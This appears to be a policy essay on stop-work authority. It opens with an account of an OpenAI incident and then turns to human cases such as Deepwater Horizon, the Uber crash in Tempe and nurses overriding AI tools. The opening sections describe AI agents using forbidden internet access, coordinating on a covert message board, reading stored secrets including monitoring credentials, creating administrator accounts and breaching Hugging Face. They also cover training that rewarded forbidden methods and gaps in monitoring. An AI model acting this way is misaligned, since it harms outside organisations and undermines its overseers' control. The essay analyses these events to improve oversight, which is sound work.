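On 12 May, during training, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note on an internal server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. The message board later spread to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

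OpenAI's technical report describes four occasions when people or monitoring tools noticed something wrong:

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they saw | What happened to the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | They continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Agents probing the internal network and using the message board | They continued, because on-call staff advised that no stop was needed |
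| 5 July | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | A crashed server, with signs that an intruder had taken control of it | OpenAI took the server offline and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool | Unusual activity involving internal accounts | Responders began stopping them after five and a half hours |

The report doesn't identify anyone the May team told. By 5 July, two groups of employees had seen the message board, but the leaders in charge of that day's response didn't know about it. If the May team reported what it saw, nobody seems to have been required to decide what to do about it.

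The on-call staff's decision on 27 June is harder to judge. They correctly traced the probing to an ExploitGym run, and an agent in a hacking test will look for things to hack. The probing was therefore a poor trigger, and the messages between agents were a much better one. It is unclear how many similar alerts the same staff had investigated and rightly dismissed. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

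OpenAI interrupted the evaluations on 5 July but restarted them too soon. Responders treated the problem as a break-in on one server. They closed the route they had found, withdrew a shared password and rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. The repairs had removed some weaknesses, but nobody had established why the agents were looking for them. A better restart condition would have required an explanation of the agents' behaviour and a small, closely watched run to check that the behaviour had stopped.

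The delay was especially harmful because some of the early runs were training runs, which can make the agents themselves more dangerous while the operator decides whether to stop. A simple comparison of the drawbacks of stopping and continuing leaves out this change. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for succeeding by forbidden means. Agents also increasingly tried to probe their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

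OpenAI could also have predicted which tasks were risky. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI gave them more time on a problem. A laboratory could reasonably set a shorter time limit for unsolved tasks and have someone watch agents more closely while they work on them. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

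### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The monitoring alerts all came at weekends, on Saturday 27 June and Sundays 5 and 19 July. The last arrived at 12:03 UTC, just after 5 a.m. in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC.

Between the alert and the stop, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took full control of a machine that their test environment ran on and created a new administrator account. It is unclear how much of the delay responders spent working out what was happening and how much finding someone who could order a stop. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of agent or task, which suggests that responders had no quick way to do so in July.

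OpenAI also did not know whom the agents had harmed. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. The two companies then realised that they might be investigating the same incident.

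### Why agents need more than one switch

Stopping the runs removed only part of the danger. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model had found key material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Other agents had changed network settings, which may have exposed some internal systems to the public internet.

Copies of a model are also easy to miss. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models behind most of the attack. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. Some staff may have believed for several days that the shutdown was complete when it wasn't.

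The law offers little help with the order of these steps. Perez finds that none of the seven instruments with binding stopping requirements fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when work may resume. The checklist below is based on what OpenAI did, with some changes to the order:

1. Cut the agents' connections to the internet and to other internal systems. OpenAI blocked all outgoing traffic from this research environment only on 20 July, the day after it began stopping runs. Cutting connections first limits the damage while people look for the runs.
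2. Stop every active run and block new ones, including any that start automatically.
3. Preserve logs, messages and files before anyone deletes or rebuilds anything. The files that OpenAI preserved led it to Hugging Face.
4. Warn outside organisations if the agents may have used their systems or credentials. Don't wait until this is certain.
5. Revoke every credential the agents could have read, in addition to those they were given. Include the credentials for the monitoring and shutdown tools.
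6. Take away shared tools. OpenAI first blocked access to the server behind the message board, then removed the server from this research environment altogether.
7. Remove what the agents left behind, and rebuild any machine they controlled. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and terminated six groups of running programs.
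8. Find every copy of the model, including versions saved earlier in training and models derived from it. Stop them all and restrict access to the weights, the numbers that make up the model.
9. Confirm the safe state. Someone outside the response team should check that no agent is running, that the old credentials no longer work and that nothing the agents started is still active. They should keep checking for at least a week, because the last copy at OpenAI turned up six days after staff had reported the shutdown.
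10. Restart one kind of work at a time, after meeting a restart condition that someone wrote down beforehand.

An engineer on a night shift can complete the first two steps if the laboratory gives her the tools. She can't do most of the others alone, since she probably has no access to the company's credentials and doesn't know where all the copies are. Her stop-work authority should therefore cover the connections and the runs, and the laboratory should name someone in advance for each remaining step. The steps can overlap, but the laboratory has to preserve evidence before it rebuilds anything, even if researchers want their server back.

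### The pauses and what ended them

After the incident, OpenAI suspended the use of its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. OpenAI also stopped some training altogether:

| OpenAI's stop | What it covered | What OpenAI did before restarting |
|---|---|---|
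| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Strengthened and tested the isolation of its research systems; extended its monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Put new safety and security requirements in place |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | Had teams of agents try to escape; repaired the flaws they found; improved its monitoring and shutdown systems |

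OpenAI imposed these stops on itself. In its accounts of the August pause, it doesn't name who ordered it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, so the leadership presumably decided.

The published restart conditions were too vague for an outsider to check. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would seek "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as intended, before starting the large run. It didn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

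OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains some evidence of this kind. Astra was the company's next model, and the large run was meant to train future versions of it. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment that offered chances to cheat. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it covers only the version OpenAI tested, and Astra may have recognised the tests.

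On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The error may have had nothing to do with that run, so the restart may still have been reasonable. But OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening barriers meant to prevent this kind of access.

Before the October restart, OpenAI tested its defences by having agents attack them. The agents found ways to escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company fixed these flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Harder routes may still exist, and OpenAI's agents had already kept working for days on seemingly impossible tasks.

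OpenAI told the public about the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported new vulnerabilities from a pilot review of the company's systems. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI therefore set the condition for its own restart and judged whether it had met it.

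Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations from 23 July. Like Meta, it disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In August, Anthropic nevertheless said its guardrails prevent the kinds of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Halting evaluations while training continues is not contradictory, but models can also misbehave in training, as OpenAI's did in May.

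Anthropic had already been through a restart with a more precise condition in June, after the US government's order led it to withdraw two models. According to Perez, access returned in stages and was complete on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic and the government could both test whether the classifier worked. But such a precise condition covers only the known problem, as did OpenAI's repairs of 5 July. A good restart condition should include a specific test of the repair and a wider search for other ways to cause the same harm.

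### Who can halt a run now

Since the incident, OpenAI has given some staff something close to stop-work authority. Its monitors examine agents' actions and, where possible, their written reasoning. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those teams may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

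Under this new rule, someone would need a reason to let runs continue, whereas on 27 June they continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop them. Speed also matters, because a pause within 30 minutes of the alert on 19 July would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

The term "false positive" could weaken the rule. The alert on 27 June was accurate, because the agents were probing the network, but the responders thought there was an innocent explanation. Under the new rule, another team might dismiss a similar alert for the same reason. OpenAI could prevent this by requiring responders to show that the activity was both harmless and within the agents' permissions. For example, an agent in a hacking test is allowed to attack its assigned target but not the company's own network.

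The rule also works only if monitoring detects the problem. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because some agents' written reasoning described the activity openly. One agent's reasoning called the activity on the message board "clearly infrastructure hacking", and that agent decided not to take part. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors for this kind of reasoning on those evaluations. But the company made its estimate after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, and the next group of agents may reveal less in their reasoning. Monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, so a laboratory in a hurry will be tempted to monitor less.

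If paged staff don't answer, the run currently continues. OpenAI is working on a system that would end evaluations automatically if nobody responds within a short time. A laboratory needs such a default if it can't guarantee that someone will respond to an alert at 5 a.m. on a Sunday.

OpenAI's published rules are much less clear about employees who notice something before the monitors do, as the team in May did. The company plans to have staff triage and escalate such observations, and it is still clarifying who may pause activity, isolate systems or approve a restart. For now, paged responders can halt a run, but other staff appear able only to report concerns. An easy improvement would be to let anyone who watches a run send the same page as the monitors. Someone would then have to decide on their concern under the same 30-minute limit.

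The laboratories' main safety documents deal mostly with what the company will do. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Even the original commitment wouldn't, by itself, have let an engineer halt a training run at night. In September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for embedded evaluators and coordinated capability checkpoints. Perez points out that such proposals concern the pace of development and don't settle how to stop a system already running.

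Perez found no binding stopping requirements in the company policies he surveyed. But OpenAI's 30-minute rule shows that a developer can adopt a rule for halting a running model within weeks of an incident. The rule appears in a blog post and a technical report, so the company could quietly drop it. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main safety document. If OpenAI put the rule into the framework that California's SB 53 requires it to publish, it would be legally required to follow the rule.

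Staff who can only report concerns need to trust the reporting channel. In 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it had suspected of leaking information about its models' designs to an outside researcher. The three had raised concerns inside the company about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control. OpenAI says it fired them for violating clear policies on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the three dispute this and say they were never told in writing what they had mishandled.

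Outsiders can't tell whose account is right, and a company needs to protect some secrets. But the researchers' former colleagues can't easily tell either, and some may decide it is safer to keep quiet. OpenAI could make that less likely by stating in writing which outside experts its staff may consult about a safety concern and what staff may tell them.

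## Why people with the right to stop often do not use it

Some people don't stop work because they fear losing their jobs, but people in no danger of punishment also fail to stop. Some of them don't recognise the hazard. Others see it but expect that stopping would only pass the same problem to the next shift. Employers need to know which reason applies, because a promise not to punish anyone doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed the danger.

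### What workers do in the field

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping an unsafe task depends on the circumstances as well as the worker's willingness. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, summarise what made stopping harder: fear of how others would respond, disagreement about the risk, and a lack of credibility or job security. A written policy helped because workers could cite it as their reason for stopping.

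Focus groups rely on memory, and people may forget the stops that went smoothly. David Provan, one of Weber's co-authors, acknowledges in the *The Safety of Work* podcast episode "How are stop work decisions made?" that his team never observed anyone deciding to stop. Jop Havinga observed such decisions over three months at a water utility, where he went out with six crews, ten workers in all, as they repaired leaks and burst pipes. He counted a stop whenever a crew decided, or even considered, not finishing a job at the planned time with its usual members.

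Water repair crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the days observed, and workers who drove out alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. They might do this because another crew had better tools or more people, for example, or because the repair would cut off customers' water around dinner time. Dispatchers didn't ask anyone to justify handing a job back. Workers didn't think of these as safety decisions, although many of these decisions made the work safer.

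Crews at the utility rarely stopped work because of its safety checklists. All but one of the crews said that at least one item on that day's lists was impossible to comply with. They did the job anyway, because the next crew would have had the same tools and the same problem, so stopping would not have changed how the work was done. Havinga saw only one stop that matched a checklist rule. A worker found that his job was inside a rail corridor, where he needed a railway observer. He already knew the rule and hadn't opened the list. He stopped and called the dispatchers to arrange an observer, which would change how the work was done.

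This was a single organisation where stopping was unusually easy, since a crew could usually pass a job to someone better equipped. Crews were more reluctant to stop when customers had no water, when the crew had already dug a hole, or when no replacement crew was free. An engineer watching AI agents late in a long run is in a similar position to a crew with an open hole, because stopping halfway wastes work and may leave a mess. Havinga accepts in the podcast that some decisions to stop are difficult, but he expects that organisations could avoid many of these difficult decisions by arranging the work differently.

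### Experiments on speaking up

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (Barzallo Salazar et al., 2014) tested how much a senior person's manner affects whether juniors speak up. The researchers trained 55 medical students on a surgical simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon told some students that their opinion was important, and told others to do as he said and save their questions for next time. Later, he deliberately gave every student the wrong instruction, which was to cut without burning. The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and didn't cut.

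Of the 28 students the surgeon had encouraged, 23 spoke up (82%), compared with 8 of the 27 he had discouraged (30%). With so few students, the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 30 to 70 percentage points, but even 30 would be a large effect from a few sentences. No group had a surgeon who said nothing on the subject, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. An employer who adds a few encouraging words to the shift briefing may therefore see a gain smaller than 52 points.

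Teaching people to speak up has had weaker results. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) reports an experiment with 71 practising anaesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. Half took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated emergency, and the rest took it afterwards. The emergency included one problem caused by a surgeon, one by a nurse and one by another anaesthesiologist. The workshop made no statistically significant difference to speaking up about any of the three, though an experiment of this size could have missed a modest benefit.

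The obstacles the anaesthesiologists mentioned most often included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and expected repercussions. Knowing the other person well appeared as both an obstacle and a help. In aviation, Havinga and colleagues report that some courses made people more willing to challenge their superiors during training, but researchers have not found that the wider training programmes improve safety.

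Simulations let researchers stage a dangerous mistake without risking a patient and vary only the surgeon's words, but they can't show how often people speak up at work. The students knew that no patient would bleed, and their careers probably didn't depend on this surgeon. Real consequences could make people more or less willing to speak up. The surgeon's mistake was also unusually clear, because he contradicted a rule the students had just learned. The engineer who finds a gap in a log can't be as sure that something is wrong. In interviews with 18 trainee surgeons for *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016), the quality of the evidence and the supervisor's approachability were among the factors that influenced whether they voiced a concern.

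### Deepwater Horizon: a crew that did not see the danger

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, according to the US government's *Safety Alert for the Macondo Well Blowout* (2011). BP was drilling the well with a rig from the contractor Transocean. Both companies let any employee call a stop, and Transocean's policy required employees to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident. Petroleum News quotes the federal investigators' finding that the crew had several reasons to use this authority, but that "no individual on the Deepwater Horizon did so on April 20."

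One reason people don't stop work is that they don't treat inconclusive evidence of safety as a reason to wait. This happened on the night before the Challenger launch, and again on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The rig's crew ran several negative pressure tests, which lower the pressure inside a well to see whether anything leaks in. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) found that the tests never showed that the cement sealing the well was sound. The crew still began replacing the heavy drilling mud in the well with seawater, and oil and gas started to flow in.

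The US Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) suggests that a right to stop wasn't enough because workers didn't always recognize the danger. Most frontline workers on the rig said they were comfortable identifying hazards. Their supervisors were less sure, because the crew's written plans didn't always identify major hazards and the right controls. One person told Transocean's reviewers that "they don't know what they don't know." A promise of immunity could hardly have helped workers who thought the well was under control. Employers also can't find this problem by asking staff whether they feel confident.

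The federal investigators listed the crew's failure to stop work after "multiple hazards and warnings" as a contributing cause, according to The Journalist's Resource. The CSB put more weight on the conditions the crew worked in. ISHN's *CSB offshore risk management regulatory oversight still inadequate in Gulf* summarises its view that people did what made sense to them, given their previous experience and what the organisation expected. These findings are compatible, since a stop could have prevented the disaster even if the crew had little chance of recognising the need for one. But they lead to different remedies. An employer who blames the crew will tell the next one to be braver, whereas fixing the conditions requires teaching crews what a failing well looks like.

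A stop-work policy can lead an employer to blame the crew. Havinga and colleagues point out that many such policies require workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which the employer can use against them after an accident. The pledge can therefore be another source of the misplaced blame that Elish describes. JPT, an oil industry journal, describes a paper that reinvestigated serious events originally blamed on a failure to stop work. The paper traced each job back to its planning to see which departments could have caught the problem before anyone started. It reports fewer events in two cases that used this method, though two cases are weak evidence.

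The CSB calls stop-work rules "a weak substitute" for involving workers in managing major hazards. Under American offshore rules, a supervisor can write a job's safety analysis and just have the crew sign it. Britain introduced elected safety representatives offshore after the Piper Alpha disaster. These representatives can inspect equipment, investigate complaints and tell the regulator if managers ignore an unsafe activity. The CSB thinks electing representatives also helps workers overcome their fear of retaliation. An AI laboratory could apply the same idea by having its engineers help write the limit statement and the list of triggers. The engineers would learn why a gap in the log matters, and could point out any trigger that their screens don't show.

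### Davis station: riders who did not press the button

The riders who left the trapped man on the escalator at Davis station didn't need expertise to see that something was wrong. According to Perez, his shirt was tightening around his throat as they passed him on the adjacent staircase. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes.

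The two who pulled at him had clearly noticed the danger and were willing to help. The video doesn't show why they didn't press the stop button. They may not have seen it, or may have thought that only staff could use it. Perez cites a study of security camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Ignoring a stranger in trouble may therefore be less common than this case suggests, although the study covered conflicts and this was a fall on an escalator.

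Someone who sees a hazard and wants to help may still not think of the stop button. An engineer who notices a strange network request from an AI agent may first type a new instruction to the agent or search the log for an explanation. Either could use up the minutes in which a pause would have helped.

### Tempe: a distracted driver and a manager's warning

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could brake and had full authority to do so. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

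The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber had cameras that recorded its drivers, but its managers rarely checked the recordings. It had also recently cut the staff in each car from two to one. Drivers find it hard to keep paying attention when a car drives itself for hours without needing help, and a driver who isn't watching the road won't know when to use their authority to brake.

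Five days before the crash that killed Herzberg, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme, emailed senior colleagues to warn them that the cars were often in collisions and that some safety drivers didn't seem to have proper training. Uber was still testing the cars when the crash happened. The pattern Miller had noticed ran across the whole fleet, so no single driver could have stopped it by braking.

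In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Arizona charged Vasquez, the safety driver, with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The outcome gives safety drivers a strong reason to watch the road. It is also a reason to refuse a shift on which they can't stay alert, since they may be prosecuted for a failure that the company helped to cause.

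Some robotaxi staff have less control than Vasquez did. When Tesla started its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put its safety monitors in the front passenger seat, out of reach of the pedals. Waymo said in 2024 that its remote staff answer questions from its cars, but that the car remains in control of the driving. Neither group can fairly be expected to prevent a crash that develops in two seconds. They could still report mistakes that the cars keep making, but this would help only if someone had to act on the reports.

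### Measures that could raise use

A senior person's invitation to speak up has the best experimental support. In the surgical experiment, the surgeon in the room gave it minutes before the mistake, so a company-wide memo may do much less. Many workplaces could do more to encourage speaking up. In *The role of communication in the operating theatre*, a survey of anaesthesiology trainees, only 36% agreed that their leaders encourage them to report incidents, and 32% disagreed. The person who approved a run of AI agents could ask the engineer at the start of the shift, "What would make you pause this tonight?" Her answer would also show whether she knows the triggers for a pause.

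There is less direct evidence for drills. Practice might have helped the riders at Davis station think of the button when they saw a trapped man, but the anaesthesiologists' workshop shows that a short course may change nothing. A laboratory should therefore have engineers halt a run and contact the containment lead, rather than only discuss when they would. Even if this doesn't make anyone more willing to halt a run, it will show whether the halt command works and whether the lead answers the phone.

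The evidence for not punishing false stops comes mainly from observation. At the water utility, workers knew that colleagues had stopped because of fatigue, that managers had listened and that nobody had been punished. Eric Bertolet, a safety manager at a group of contractors, told SHRM, an association for human resources staff, that he recommends thanking people for a stop even when everyone then agrees that the work was safe. He says anyone who still thinks it is unsafe should be given other work, without retribution. This is only one manager's advice. The rule against punishing false stops should also cover bonuses and appraisals, because an engineer who loses a bonus over a delayed run will see that as punishment, whatever her employer calls it.

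Operators with immunity can still fear embarrassment. *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety* lists fear of seeming incompetent among nurses' reasons for keeping quiet. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* cites a review in which nurses in East Asian hospitals, faced with a strict hierarchy, preferred formal reports to raising a concern directly. But a formal report can arrive too late. A pause command could help people who dislike confrontation, since an engineer can use it without first telling her manager that he is wrong.

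Nurses also keep quiet because they expect nothing to change, which is a reason to tell people what happened after they stopped something. Bertolet would publish every incident to the whole workforce, with the corrections and lessons. But feedback can also discourage people. Crews at the water utility's most remote depot were more likely than others to hear what became of the jobs they had handed back. They also mentioned the extra work for colleagues more often than other crews did. If the engineer learns only that her pause delayed a project by a day, she may hesitate next time. She should hear what the check found and what the laboratory changed, or why it changed nothing.

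Havinga and colleagues recommend giving workers another way to complete the job, which they can arrange themselves. The engineer could have standing permission to move a doubtful run to a closed network with five agents instead of twenty. The safety driver could drive the car himself when it starts to snow, so the passengers still reach their stop. Nobody has tested this on AI systems, but it removes much of the pressure to continue, because workers no longer have to choose between finishing the work and abandoning it. It wouldn't have been enough in Tempe, where the driver didn't see that she needed to act.

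### What the number of stops can tell an employer

Suppose an AI laboratory records no stops in 100 shifts. Either nothing went wrong or nobody spoke up, and the count can't distinguish between them. If h is the share of shifts with a real hazard and a is the chance that staff stop the run when there is one, then

justified stops per shift = h × a.

Very different workplaces can have the same product, as in this invented example:

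| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts with a real hazard | 1% | 9% |
| Chance that staff stop the run when there is one | 90% | 10% |
| Justified stops per 1,000 shifts | 9 | 9 |
| Missed stops per 1,000 shifts | 1 | 81 |

Each laboratory has about a 40% chance of going 100 shifts without a justified stop. A manager who compared only their stops would think the laboratories were equally safe.

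Unannounced drills can show how often staff stop a run when they should. Suppose laboratories A and B each planted a gap in the log on 20 shifts, and staff paused the run about 18 times at A and twice at B. Dividing the number of real, justified stops by the response rate in the drills roughly estimates the number of real hazards. At B, 9 justified stops divided by a response rate of 0.1 gives 90 hazards, so staff probably missed about 81. The true number could be higher, because planted signs may be clearer than real ones and staff may guess that they are in a drill.

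A laboratory can also search its records for triggers and count how many led to a pause. This is easier with AI agents than on a drilling rig, because the laboratory can record nearly everything the agents do. OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 would count as a trigger that did not lead to a pause. This method finds only the triggers someone thought to list, so reviewers should also read a random sample of ordinary runs.

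When a failure would do far more harm than a stop, most stops should turn out to be unnecessary. If every stop at a laboratory was justified, its staff are probably waiting until they are almost certain something is wrong.

A high number of stops is harder to interpret. Bertolet thinks that frequent stops point to "bigger safety problems", but Toyota's workers routinely pull their cord thousands of times. The reasons for the stops can help show which explanation applies. If operators pause ten times over the same missing log, the logging needs repair. Ten pauses for different oddities suggest that people are paying attention.

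Comparing counts of stops also requires a common definition of a stop. Havinga counted stops on more than half of his days at the water utility because he included every job that a crew handed over. If he had counted only those that followed from a safety checklist, he would have found only one stop in three months. Setting a target for either figure is risky, because a team that must reach ten stops a month can easily invent a few, and a team that earns a bonus for having none will soon leave them unrecorded.

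## Nurses and insurance reviewers: the right in health care

Nurses disagree with software on ordinary shifts, so hospitals show how these rights work in daily use. A nurse can easily tell a colleague that an alert looks wrong, but it is often unclear whether the nurse may act on that opinion and who has to agree first.

### What nurses report about changing a score

National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 nurses between January and March 2024. About half worked for employers that use software to estimate how much care each patient needs from health records, and 69% of that group said their own assessments differed from the software's. At facilities with software that predicts complications or discharge needs, 40% of nurses said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgment (Advisory Board, 2024).

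The survey also asked about automated handoffs, in which software writes the report that one nurse would otherwise give to the next. Only 12% of respondents had used them, but 48% of that group said the reports didn't match their own assessments. Breslin, a nurse, gives two examples in ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*. He walked into a patient's room without a mask because the report hadn't mentioned that the patient had COVID. Another report didn't mention that a new patient had a weak immune system, and Breslin was caring for patients with COVID and flu at the same time. A right to override would not have helped him, because he had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

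The union polled its own members and used the results to call for "an immediate pause" on AI in health care. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes it as one of the earliest and most forceful critics of AI among American unions, though it doesn't reject the technology outright. Nurses with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. The 69% also measures disagreement, and some of those nurses may have been wrong. The 40% is ambiguous too, since a nurse who can't edit a score may still be free to ignore it.

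There seems to be no independent survey of whether nurses may override AI. The closest is a 2026 survey by Incredible Health, which runs a job marketplace for nurses. It had 2,240 respondents, according to beSpacific's *Annual State of Nursing Report*. *As AI becomes integral to nursing* (Pearson, 2026) reports that only 8% said their employer had spelled out what it wanted them to do with AI, and 46% had received no AI training in the past year. These figures can't confirm the union's 40%, but they suggest that many nurses wouldn't know the rules on overriding AI even if their hospital had some.

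### Who can change the schedule

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), published in November 2026 by the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, lists AI tools that nurses named in focus groups, adds others from industry and news sources, and sorts them by what they do on the ward. It leaves out older scoring systems that add up points under fixed rules. The report opens with Susan, a fictional composite of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI in a 12-hour shift, including charting summaries, suggested orders and an on-screen "AI nurse" that explains discharge instructions. She has also spent a week looking for someone who can override the schedule and has found no one.

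The study looks closely at Timpani, which schedules nurses; Oxevision, a camera system that monitors patients; and Epic's charting software. HCA Healthcare, a hospital company, developed Timpani with the software firm Palantir and uses it in more than 130 hospitals. According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a psychiatric nurse in Missouri told the researchers that a team in Nashville controlled the schedules, that nobody at his facility could change them, and that staff could reach the team only through the app. HCA replied that nurse managers at its hospitals can change or override a schedule when patients need it.

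Both accounts could be true if managers have the authority but ward staff don't know it, or can't reach a manager at night. HCA could settle the matter by asking the nurse in charge of a night shift to change an assignment and timing how long it takes.

A bad schedule, like a bad alert, can put patients at risk. A schedule that sends a surgical nurse to the cardiac unit creates a competence problem, which the nurse then has to raise. WGCU's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports that in a union survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani, respondents said it made shifts more likely to be understaffed or to lack the right mix of skills. Palantir has called the union's claims baseless and credits its software with preventing deaths.

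The AI Now study is small. Its focus groups had 16 nurses from six states, and about 60 attended a later workshop. All were members of National Nurses United, and none of those interviewed had used Oxevision. HCA objected that 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable measure of its software. Wells and Park accept that they can't tell how common these experiences are, but their evidence is enough to show that a nurse can work under an AI system without knowing who may overrule it.

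### One sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals have used software to predict it for more than a decade. The software can notice things that a busy nurse may miss. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, gives the example of a heart rate that climbs from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. He told Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, that a model can combine that trend with a borderline fever and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

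The nurse may know something the software has missed, too. In March 2025 the Associated Press described a case in a Nevada emergency department, where an alert flagged a new patient and the hospital's protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid at once. Adam Hart, the nurse, examined the patient and realised that he was on dialysis. Failing kidneys can't clear that much fluid, which may collect in the lungs. Hart raised this with the supervising nurse, who told him to follow the protocol. A doctor who happened to be nearby stepped in, and the patient received the fluid slowly.

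Hart recognised the problem and escalated it promptly, but the first person he asked gave the wrong answer, and he had no set procedure for asking anyone else. Luckily for his patient, a doctor was within earshot.

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse and union representative at UC Davis Medical Center in California, described a stricter arrangement to the Wall Street Journal in 2023. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She thought it was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood results. She said that she could override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and that she risked discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, as the protocol required, and the alert proved false.

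That false alert doesn't show that the protocol was bad. Taking blood is a fairly easy way to check, although it carries some risk of infection for a patient with leukaemia. The threat of discipline is much harder to defend. Nobody blames a nurse for obeying a false alert, but a mistaken override could end the nurse's career, so a sensible nurse will obey alerts that they have good reason to doubt.

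### What it costs to wait for a doctor

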